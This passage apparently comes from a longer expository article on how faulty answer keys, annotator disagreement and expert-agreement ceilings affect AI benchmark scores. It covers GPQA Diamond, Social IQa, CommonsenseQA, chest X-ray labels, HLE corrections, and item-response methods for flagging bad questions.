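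The 26% could be too high or too low. Experts make mistakes they never notice, which would put some sound questions in the doubtful group. They can also choose the keyed answer to a faulty question by luck or because they share the writer's misconception, which would keep that question out of the doubtful group. More validators would have helped, but the dataset already cost about $120,000, at nearly $100 an hour for roughly two hours of expert time per question.

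Rein proposes using the expert agreement rate, 74%, as an estimate of the ceiling. Up to that point, a rising score on the full pool means that models are getting better at science, provided they learn to answer the sound questions first. Beyond it, he argues, improvement will come largely from predicting question writers' mistakes. This estimate sets $g$ to zero in the ceiling formula. But a perfect solver who guessed on the doubtful questions would reach 80.5%, so scores between 74% and about 80% don't require any skill at predicting mistakes.

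Such mistakes can be predictable. One GPQA physics question asks for the mathematical operators that describe a process adding noise to a quantum state. The wording wrongly assigns the operators to the state instead of the process, and one formula contains an error. One validator still agreed that a solver could find the keyed answer by eliminating options that broke known conditions, and a physicist who later contacted Rein could also tell which option was correct. The second validator pointed out the faulty wording, but the designers revised questions only once, after the first validation, so the error stayed. A question can therefore contain a mistake and still be solvable, which raises $g$ on faulty items well above the guessing rate. Scores above the ceiling can still rank models, but the ranking partly reflects how well they predict other people's mistakes, which Rein considers a useful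 skill in its own right.

Most published GPQA scores are for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both validators matched the key, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. Because of this selection, the 65% and 74% figures don't apply to Diamond. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of its questions are objectively correct and guesses, without a measurement, that the true share is near the top of that range.

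Requiring both experts to match the answer key removes most faulty questions if matches on those questions are random, but fewer if the experts share the question writers' misconceptions. As a rough calculation, suppose 26% of the original pool was faulty and each expert matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions. To average 65% overall, experts must have matched it on 79% of the sound ones. If the two experts' errors were independent, both would match on about 62% of sound questions and 6% of faulty ones. About 3% of the questions with two matches would then be faulty, or roughly seven out of 198. If shared misconceptions led experts to match the key on half of the faulty questions instead, the faulty share would be 15%, or about 30 questions.

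GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking last updated on September 1, 2026 and since archived, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Gemini's score equals nine missed questions. First and third place are one and a half questions apart, which is too small a difference to show which model knows more science. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, removed Diamond from its main index because models had saturated it.

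The experts' 65% includes all the questions that the Diamond filter later removed, so comparing it with the models' 95% does not show that models lead by 30 points. The validators' own answers cannot provide a fair human score on Diamond either, because the designers used those answers to choose the questions.

Model scores give some evidence of how many Diamond questions are faulty. If 15% were, a model that answered every sound question correctly would still have to match the answer key on 70% of the faulty ones to reach 95.45%. That could happen if the key's mistakes are predictable or if the model saw the answers during training, but a small number of faulty questions is the simpler explanation. Corrected versions of GPQA test this more directly.

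### Agreement between people is not a cap on models

Rein's ceiling is based on how often experts agree with the answer key. Many researchers have made a stronger claim about agreement between annotators. They say that if two people give the same answer only 70% of the time, no model can match a person's answers more often than that. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this idea with help from a professional literature-search service. They found prominent researchers asserting it but nobody citing evidence for it.

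They also found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. One set of systems detected deception in real trials. That case is easy to explain, because whether someone lied doesn't depend on what annotators think, and people detected lies only slightly better than chance. Other cases are harder to interpret because researchers usually compared an agreement statistic with an F1 score, and the two are equivalent only for some tasks.

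Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided that problem by simulating the annotators and using the same measure for people and model. In their first experiment, each item is a number $x$ drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and each of two annotators independently labels it "yes" with probability

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

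Large values of $x$ nearly always get a yes, and values near zero get a yes about half the time. Each annotator labeled 500 training items, and the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the combined 1,000 labels. They compared the model with each annotator on 100 new items, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

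The model wins because it doesn't waver. Take an item to which 70% of people would answer yes. Two people agree on it if both say yes or both say no, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. More generally, if a share $p$ of people favors the more popular of two answers,

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \le p \quad \text{for } p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

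with equality only when people are evenly split or unanimous. On every other item, someone who always gives the popular answer matches people more often than they match each other.

Besides wavering, real annotators differ in their standards, and real models lack some of the information that people use. Richie and colleagues added both complications in a second experiment. They gave one annotator a lower threshold for saying yes, made the annotators more consistent, hid one of the annotators' two clues from the model, and added randomness to the model's answers. The model scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

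Agreement was higher than the model's score in the other eight combinations. In all eight, the model was missing a clue, and in seven its answers were also partly random. The researchers chose settings in which either could be higher, so 46 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often models score above agreement in practice. But the model also scored higher in a setting they considered realistic, where the kappa between annotators was 0.61 and the model was missing some information.

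The mistaken belief that agreement between annotators limits model scores has had practical consequences. Richie and colleagues cite a 2015 project that collected new word-similarity ratings partly because models had reached the level of annotator agreement on the older datasets. If agreement wasn't the limit, those datasets could still have been used to measure progress. In the first simulation, agreement and model performance correlated at 0.48 across runs, so low agreement is a reason to expect low model scores, but it doesn't set a maximum.

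### Matching a person and matching a consensus

How far a model outscores people depends on whose answers are in the key. Suppose that on every item of a test, 60% of people prefer the same one of two answers. A typical person chooses the more popular answer 60% of the time, while a solver that has learned which answer is more popular always chooses it.

| Solver | Key is one other person's answer | Key is the majority of five people | Key is the majority of a very large group |
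| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical person | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Consistent solver | 60% | 68% | 100% |

The coin-toss model describes only the typical person with a large-group key. At $p$ = 0.6, a classifier that answers like a randomly chosen expert has an expected accuracy of 60%, but the consistent solver scores 100% on the same items. Elangovan and colleagues apply the 60% figure to any classifier, human or machine. They reply to Richie and colleagues that a model could outscore people in this range by chance, because scores between 50 and 70 out of 100 are all likely at $p$ = 0.6. Chance can explain a single result, but the simulated model's advantage was an average over 100 runs and far larger than chance would produce.

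A model that predicts the consensus can therefore score higher than every person in the group without detecting anything they missed. On MNLI, the expected individual accuracy was 88.5%, but a model that always gave the answer a hundred people would favor could score up to about 95%. It would lose the other 5 points because the answer key is based on only five votes per item, and a hundred new votes changed about 5% of the labels.

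An answer that matches the consensus can still be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the true answers.

Such a bound holds only if the model doesn't share people's mistakes. A model that learned the original annotators' habits would label the headphones item "follows", which matches the key but is wrong.

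*SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the two kinds of comparison get mixed up. At least three people rated each of 1,200 figures from computer-science papers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity and consistency with the caption. The best AI system, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, came within one point of the raters' mean overall score on 93.4% of the figures, while two human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time.

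Deng and colleagues point out that these percentages measure different things. Averaging removes most of the individual raters' quirks from the mean, while a comparison between two raters includes the quirks of both. If raters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, raters who come within a point of each other 71.5% of the time will come within a point of the true consensus about 87% of the time. That would reduce the model's apparent lead from 22 percentage points to about 6.

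Even the remaining lead is weak evidence of skill, because most of the figures had similar scores. A program that gave every figure the average score of 8.13 would come within one point of the raters' mean score 87.9% of the time. The AI system does better than that program, and its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the human means, so it detects some differences in quality. The researchers reject the conclusion that the system is superhuman on consistency with captions, where two raters came within a point of each other only 52.5% of the time.

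For tasks like these, the correct limit depends on the full spread of human answers. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the formula for a key that consists of one randomly chosen person's answer to each item. If a share $p_i(y)$ of people would give item $i$ the label $y$, the lowest possible error rate over $M$ items is

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - \max_y p_i(y)\right)$$

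For items that split 60 to 40, this is 40%, so the consistent solver in the table scores 60% against one other person.

The formula is exact, but it relies on inexact inputs. Inoshita applied it to GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labeled by emotion, with an average of only 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated minimum error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method, so the highest achievable accuracy could be anywhere from about 61% to 74%.

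The same uncertainty affects claims that a model has reached its limit. Estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103% across the methods. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the theoretical minimum, so Inoshita treats it as a sign of a faulty estimate or a mismatched comparison, not of superhuman performance. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

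## Human and model accuracy on disputed items

A benchmark's total score doesn't show which items account for the gap between people and models. Researchers can find out by scoring both groups separately on disputed items and on the rest. Palta and colleagues, who collected the plausibility ratings for the question about Ash's test, did this for two commonsense benchmarks.

### Rating the options one at a time

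They drew 125 items at random from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. Each annotator saw a question with just one of its options and rated that option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated two options for the same question. Each of the 1,000 options received five ratings. In a separate task, people saw the whole item and voted for the best answer. Each item got five votes, and five more if no option had won a majority by at least two.

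The option with the highest average rating was not the keyed answer on 28 of the 125 items from each benchmark (22.4%). Palta and colleagues flagged these items and inspected them for faults, along with an equal number of unflagged items. An item could have more than one fault.

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguous: the solver has to assume something | Robin changed a messy Aubrey into clean clothes. Is Robin a kind caretaker, someone who puts in thought, or a reliable friend? |
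| Options don't fit the question | Riley looks at Jesse's new haircut. What will happen to Jesse? (Compliment Jesse's hair, go for a haircut, or see the haircut) |
| Incoherent question | A flower grew tall to compete for sunlight. What did its neighbor do? (The options include "park" and "vase") |
| No good option | What must a person do if their captain dies at sea? (The options include having a party and crossing a road) |
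| No prominent issue | What do people do after an unexpectedly decent outcome? (The options include thanking God and talking to each other) |

Ambiguity and badly fitting options were the most common faults in the flagged items, while the great majority of unflagged items had no prominent issue. The 22.4% figure is not the share of items with wrong keys, because an average of five ratings is noisy and some sound items must have been flagged. When people voted on whole items, the majority matched the key on more than 87% of the items in each sample.

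### Splitting the gap by item type

Palta and colleagues gave the same questions to nine language models, including a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The reported percentages fit 115 scored items per benchmark, probably because ten others served as examples in the prompts. The overall gap is the sum of the gaps on each type of item, weighted by that type's share of the items.

| Benchmark and items | Number | People | GPT-4 | Points added to the overall gap |
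| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social IQa, flagged | 26 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 3.9 |
| Social IQa, others | 89 | 94.4% | 89.9% | 3.5 |
| Social IQa, all | 115 | 89.1% | 81.7% | 7.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, flagged | 27 | 70.4% | 59.3% | 2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA, others | 88 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 0.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, all | 115 | 87.4% | 84.3% | 3.0 |

The last column is calculated from item counts, so it can differ slightly from figures calculated from the rounded percentages. Flagged items made up less than a quarter of each sample but accounted for about half of the gap between GPT-4 and people on Social IQa and six sevenths of the gap on CommonsenseQA. Without them, GPT-4 would have trailed people by 4.5 points on Social IQa and 0.6 points on CommonsenseQA.

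These results depend on very few answers. People matched the answer key on 4.5 more of the flagged Social IQa items than GPT-4 did (the half is presumably a tied vote) and on three more of the flagged CommonsenseQA items. The 17-point gap on the 26 flagged Social IQa items has a standard error of about 13 points, assuming the two scores are independent. The human score is also a majority vote of five to ten people, while each model answered alone.

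Two smaller models show that equal total scores can hide differences on flagged and unflagged items. Yi 9B and Yi 34B both scored 87.0% on Social IQa, about two points below people. Yi 34B matched people on the unflagged items, at 94.4%, so its entire deficit came from the flagged ones, where it scored 61.5%. Yi 9B scored 73.1% on the flagged items, slightly above people, but 91.0% on the unflagged ones. Yi 34B is the better choice for someone who cares about questions with clear answers.

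Palta and colleagues conclude that flagged items lower models' accuracy more than people's. That holds for GPT-4 on both benchmarks and for the average model on Social IQa, where the model's accuracy fell 30 points and people's fell 23. On CommonsenseQA, however, the average model's accuracy fell 19 points and people's fell 22.

A lower score on flagged items doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment. On the 27 flagged CommonsenseQA items, GPT-4 chose the most popular human answer 74.1% of the time but matched the key only 59.3% of the time. So on at least about four items, it was marked wrong for giving the most popular human answer.

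### When people's own votes decide which items are disputed

In an appendix, Palta and colleagues used a second criterion, which flagged an item as problematic if people's vote on the whole question went against the answer key or was nearly tied. This reversed the result, and GPT-4 scored higher than people on the flagged items. On Social IQa, GPT-4 scored 54.5% and people scored 22.7%. On CommonsenseQA, the scores were 50.0% and 8.3%.

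The percentages imply only about 11 and 6 flagged items, but the reversal would probably appear in a larger sample too, because the selection rule puts items that people missed into the flagged group. If the researchers had flagged the items that GPT-4 missed, GPT-4 would have scored zero on them. A fair comparison needs someone other than the test-takers to identify the disputed items. The plausibility ratings come closer to this, since they are separate from the votes that produced the human score.

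### Chest X-rays: a larger human lead where experts agree

The separation is cleaner in a medical imaging study by Elangovan and colleagues, who tested their coin-toss model of expert disagreement on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently marked nine findings as present or absent on each X-ray, and their majority vote set the key. Three other radiologists supplied the human score. The table compares the average accuracy of these three with that of two models on three of the findings.

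| Finding | Vote behind the key | Images | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| | 4–1 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
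| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |

On support devices, radiologists led Gemini 3 by 21 points overall. By the same calculation used for the commonsense items, about 18 of those points come from images on which the experts were unanimous, and only half a point comes from images on which they split 3–2. This is the opposite of CommonsenseQA, where GPT-4's deficit came mostly from disputed items.

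Across all nine findings, the radiologists' average lead over Gemini 3 was 2.7 points on 3–2 images, 9.2 on 4–1 images and 10.2 on unanimous ones. Much of this increase came from two findings, support devices and a widened central part of the chest. On the other seven, the average leads were 1.3, 6.7 and 5.0 points. On edema (fluid in the lungs), however, Gemini 3 was more accurate than the radiologists at every level of agreement, and its lead was largest on 3–2 images, at 75% to 60%.

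Elangovan and colleagues highlight the F1 scores for an enlarged heart. Over all images, radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, so they appear about equal. On the unanimous images, radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. But this second comparison is fragile because only six of those 162 images (about 3.7%) show an enlarged heart according to the key. The accuracies are more stable, and they are also higher for radiologists (98%) than for Gemini 3 (91%).

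The researchers repeated the split on MNLI, the language inference benchmark, but instead of collecting new human answers, they simulated another person by picking one of the original five labels at random. The simulated person is always right on unanimous items, so the 11-point lead over a Claude Sonnet model is partly a result of the method. On 3–2 items, the simulated person and the model both scored 61%. The chest X-rays are better evidence because the three radiologists had no part in setting the answer key.

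### Why the gap can grow or shrink

A simple calculation for yes/no items accounts for much of the difference. Let $k$ be the probability that the key contains the answer most experts would give. A person chooses that popular answer with probability $p$, and a model chooses it with probability $m$. Either one scores a point by choosing the popular answer when the key has it, or the unpopular answer when the key has that. If these choices are independent of how the key came out, the person's lead is

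$$[pk+(1-p)(1-k)]-[mk+(1-m)(1-k)]=(p-m)(2k-1)$$

Suppose a person picks the popular answer 90% of the time and a model picks it 70% of the time. The lead depends on the key:

| Chance that the key has the popular answer | Person's score | Model's score | Person's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 30% | 34% | 42% | −8 points |

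When five radiologists split 3–2, a different five might well have reached the opposite verdict, so $k$ is well below 100% and the human lead shrinks. It shrinks further because each radiologist is less likely to choose the popular answer on such an image. When researchers flag items because people voted against the key, $k$ falls below 50% and the human lead turns negative, as it did in Palta and colleagues' appendix. Their items have three or five options, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the same reasoning holds.

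The items flagged by plausibility ratings are different because people still matched the key on about 70% of them. On many of these items, the key's answer was evidently the popular one, but the separate ratings had failed to identify it. People may also have recognized which answer the question's writer had in mind once they saw the options side by side. If GPT-4 was worse at this, its accuracy on flagged items would have dropped relative to people's even if it knew as much about everyday life.

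The number of answer options also affects how far a model can fall behind people without scoring below chance. On 3–2 X-rays, chance accuracy was 50% and radiologists scored in the 60s, a gap of less than 20 points. On the flagged Social IQa items, chance accuracy was about 33% and people scored 71.2%, a gap of about 38 points.

How far people led the models also depended on the models' weaknesses. GPT-4 matched the answer key on about nine in ten unflagged commonsense items, so people could not lead by much. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 missed more than a quarter of the support-device labels that all five radiologists had agreed on.

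### HUME and model wins on low-agreement tasks

Models sometimes beat people by the widest margins on tasks where people agree least. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) studied this with text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It compared 13 such models with people on 16 datasets, some in several languages, for 26 combinations of task and language. The tasks were to classify texts, group them by topic, rank them by relevance and rate how similar two texts are.

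People averaged 77.6 and the best model averaged 80.1. Ten of the 13 models scored below people. The human answers came from the researchers themselves, with two annotators for each English task and one for each task in another language. Each task had only 20 to 50 items.

The next table shows some of the English results. GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, got the same instructions as the people but wasn't tested on grouping. The agreement measures differ by task type, but all can be read like kappa.

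| Task | Agreement between two people | People | Best embedding model | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion in short posts | 0.39 | 45.8 | 75.4 | 37.5 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.24 | 77.5 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Toxic comments | 0.55 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 73.3 |
| Grouping research papers | 0.00 | 49.2 | 84.6 | – |
| Grouping texts about cities | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 | – |
| Ranking news articles (News21) | 0.85 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.9 |
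| Ranking news articles (Core17) | 0.80 | 85.2 | 98.8 | 76.6 |

El Assadi and colleagues argue that a model's lead on a low-agreement task often reflects skill at reproducing the dataset's labeling habits rather than a better understanding of the texts. Two people grouped a set of papers in unrelated ways because a paper on matching sound to video, for example, could belong with computer vision, machine learning or audio processing. The emotion dataset also contains outright errors. Its answer key lists "joy" for a writer who feels "very cheated" because a partner plays games for hours while the writer supports the family.

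The emotion results fit this explanation. An embedding doesn't name an emotion, so a simple classifier first learns from labeled examples to map embeddings to the dataset's labels. People and GPT-5 had only the instructions, and the best embedding model beat both by around 30 points or more. (The main text lists 87.1 as that model's emotion score, but this is its average over the four English classification tasks.) BERT's lead on the Quora questions had a similar cause.

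*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, a study of image classifiers by Singh and Pakrashi (2026), found the same kind of consistency in models trained on a dataset's labels. All eight models agreed on 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs, while the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7%. On half of the photographs, the models all agreed but the annotators disagreed. That figure exaggerates the ambiguity, since around 50 people labeled each photograph and a single mistake was enough to break unanimity. Still, the models were more consistent than the people, which is how Richie and colleagues' simulated model outscored its annotators.

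Annotators can disagree even when the answer key is sound, though. On English sentiment, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.24, yet GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both matched all 40 labels without task-specific training. Unless the labels were already in the models' training data, a careful reader can work out those answers and the disagreement came from the annotators, so it would be a mistake to discard the dataset for low agreement.

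Low agreement can't explain all the model wins either. People agreed strongly when they ranked news articles, and the best embedding models still led them by 7 to 14 points on the three news tasks. Taking the best of 13 models on each task overstates their lead somewhat, especially with so few items, but probably not by that much. General-purpose language models did much worse than people at ranking, with the best of nine averaging 78.0 against 88.3 for people. But GPT-5 was almost level with people on the classification tasks, where people agreed less, a pattern that resembles the chest X-ray results.

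People beat every embedding model on only four of the 26 combinations of task and language: sentiment in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian, and similarity ratings in Arabic. El Assadi and colleagues used only one annotator for each of these four, so their data can't show whether people would agree on the items. GPT-5, which is not an embedding model, outscored the annotator on Norwegian sentiment, 92.5% to 85.0%.

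The published human scores also require careful reading. The two people who labeled the sentiment of tweets have a joint score of 84.4%. This can't be their average accuracy, because then both would have been right, and so agreed, on at least 68.8% of the tweets, but they agreed on only 62.2%. The score must combine their answers in some other way.

### Splits with newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might match human accuracy on both flagged and unflagged commonsense items. Nobody appears to have repeated Palta and colleagues' experiment with a current model. The closest recent work measures how often models agree with people, not how often models and people each agree with the answer key.

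Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes/no labeling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, labeled 100 texts from each study, as did 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All followed the same written rules, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models were also more likely to disagree with the researchers and with one another on texts that the researchers disagreed about.

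People and models could struggle with the same texts because those texts are hard, even though they have a correct answer. Nakamura and colleagues therefore rewrote a vague set of rules, and agreement rose among people and between people and capable models. The vague rules must have caused some of the original disagreement, just as ambiguous wording did in the AmbiEnt experiment. The study can't show who was right because it has no independent answer key.

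*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) also found that people and models struggled with the same ambiguous texts, and its results improved markedly without them. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar pattern when reasoning models chose between two posts in content moderation dilemmas. The models made the same choice as a person on 75–95% of the pairs that took them the least reasoning, but on only 51–63% of those that took the most (chance agreement is 50%). However, only one person judged each pair, so it's unclear whether people would disagree with each other on the pairs that took the models the most reasoning.

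Disputed items can also affect comparisons between models. *DLWM* (2026) tests models on questions about images, each with ten human answers. On the 18.6% of questions where fewer than seven people gave the most common answer, the DLWM model scored 67.8% and an earlier model scored 64.8%. On the rest, they scored 77.9% and 77.3%. The low-agreement questions account for more than half of the overall gain of about one point. The newer model may interpret difficult images better, or it may be better at guessing which answer people usually give.

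People and models can get equal scores but fail on different items. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Gemini 3 Pro each answered about 82% of 500 questions about document collections correctly. Agreement between their results was low (kappa 0.24), and on 107 questions only one of the two was correct. These figures imply that both failed on roughly 35 questions, compared with about 15 if their failures had been unrelated.

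A designer should check those 35 or so questions first for faulty keys, though they may just be hard. Most of the other human failures can't be due to a keyed answer that is impossible to reach, since Gemini reached it. Of the 86 questions people missed, 24 were easy for most of the models tested, and the researchers attribute these misses to attention fatigue and overlooked negations.

Some gaps between people and models are widest on items that nobody disputes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated images to target particular vision models and asked ten people to sort each image into one of two categories. Even on images that all ten people classified alike, four models agreed with them only 45.3–54.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Ambiguity in the images can't explain this gap. However, the images were made to expose the models'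 weaknesses, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models would do on ordinary photographs.

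## How correcting the answer key changes scores

Scoring disputed items separately leaves the answer key unchanged. In an *audit*, researchers correct the items themselves. They usually begin by flagging suspect items, because checking thousands of questions by hand takes too much work. Experts review the flagged items and then change the key, reword the question, or remove the item. The researchers then rescore the models.

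Removing items raises a solver's score if the solver did worse on them than on the benchmark as a whole. If researchers remove a share $u$ of the items, and the solver had matched the key on a share $g$ of those, a total score of $T$ becomes

$$T' = \frac{T - u\,g}{1-u}$$

Suppose a solver scored 70% overall but matched the key on only 20% of the items that the researchers later removed. If those items made up a tenth of the benchmark, removing them raises the score to (0.70 − 0.02) / 0.90, or 75.6%, without any change in the solver's answers. Changing the key instead turns some wrong answers into right ones and vice versa.

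### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 very difficult questions collected from specialists in many academic fields. The designers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. Reviewers then rated the rest, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the designers ran a bug bounty to find remaining mistakes.

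Rejecting the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that remain. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If models solve 80% of the sound questions and never match a wrong key, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. The faulty share rises from 5% to 21%, and a five-minute review won't catch many of the faulty questions.

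In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, reported that 29 ± 3.7% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of it and expect it to be a solid, and it does not appear in published tables of the Earth's noble gases. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

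The HLE team (Phan and colleagues) responded with its own expert review, which found expert disagreement on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% when they counted every question on which at least one expert dissented, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's. The counting rule could therefore explain most of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Neither figure is strictly an error rate, because dissenting experts and published papers can be wrong.

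*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough correction. Outside experts checked the wording and answer of every question, several models attempted each one eight times, and an internal group of experts made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models proposed others, and the internal experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. Another 689 remain unresolved.

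Zhai and colleagues accepted a question only on positive evidence that it was sound, and some of their 1,143 revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Their results therefore don't show that 73% of HLE is faulty. The table compares model scores on the text-only questions before and after correction. "Changed" questions have new wording or a new answer. The last column is calculated from the others.

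| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | about 35% |
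| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | about 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 and 38.04 points. If its other answers scored the same as before, the changed questions must make up 9.95 / 38.04 of the set, or 26%. The same calculation gives the same share for most of the other models. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect scores, according to these reviewers.

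The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the models in the same order. With the corrected key, however, the weaker models did surprisingly well on the changed questions. Grok scored 43% on those and about 24% on the unchanged questions, while Gemini scored about the same on both. One possible reason is that the changed questions are easier. An easy question with a wrong key would have passed the original filter, because models that answered it correctly would have been marked wrong. The unchanged questions also include unresolved ones, whose keys may still be wrong.

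Models helped flag the questions and proposed corrections, so some of the corrected answers in the key could be mistakes that many models share. Human experts made the final choice, which reduces this risk. Measuring it would require giving the same questions to experts who hadn't seen any model's answer.

Some corrections also pick one side of a dispute. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One HLE question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because the two jobs use different hardware routines that give slightly different numbers. The new answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. Zhai and colleagues treat the old answer as a confusion of theory with engineering, but an engineer who had watched real systems might defend it.

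### Flagging items by their pattern of answers

Experts can't review every question in a benchmark the size of MMLU, which has 14,000. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, therefore use the answers models have already given to decide which questions experts should read first. They start from the assumption that a model's average score is an adequate summary of its ability. Under standard conditions, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly must then have the form

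$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. A better model is more likely to be right on every question, however hard. It follows that success on any question should correlate positively with success on every other question and with the total score. A question that breaks this pattern is suspect.

Suppose six models score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 overall. If only the best three answer a question correctly, the correlation between results on that question and total scores is 0.88. If only the worst three match the key, the correlation is −0.88, and the most likely explanation is that the key is wrong. Truong and colleagues combine this measure with two others based on correlations between pairs of questions.

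Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions the method flagged. That figure is the best result, not the average, and it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems where earlier researchers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, the new measures found faulty questions faster than simple disagreement among models or Fleiss' kappa did. Their success rate fell quickly as reviewers went further down the list of flagged questions, and no single measure found every fault.

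Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, from third-lowest place to second-highest. Because 88 of the 997 questions were invalid, correction could change the gap between two models by at most about 9 points, so R1 had trailed each model it overtook by no more than that. Some errors on such benchmarks come from the grading software rather than the question or key. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

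The GSM8K annotations came from Vendrow and colleagues, who cleaned several sets of questions to create what they call platinum benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). Models still failed some of the cleaned questions. If the cleaning worked, those failures are model errors, which are easier to see once the faulty questions are gone.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible equation:

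$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is again ability, $b$ is difficulty, and $a$ controls how sharply accuracy changes with ability. The parameter $c$ is the chance that a model with no ability matches the key, and $d$ is the chance that an extremely strong model does. On a sound question, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the equation to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0. They flag the question if the second version fits better, because that means stronger models match the key less often.

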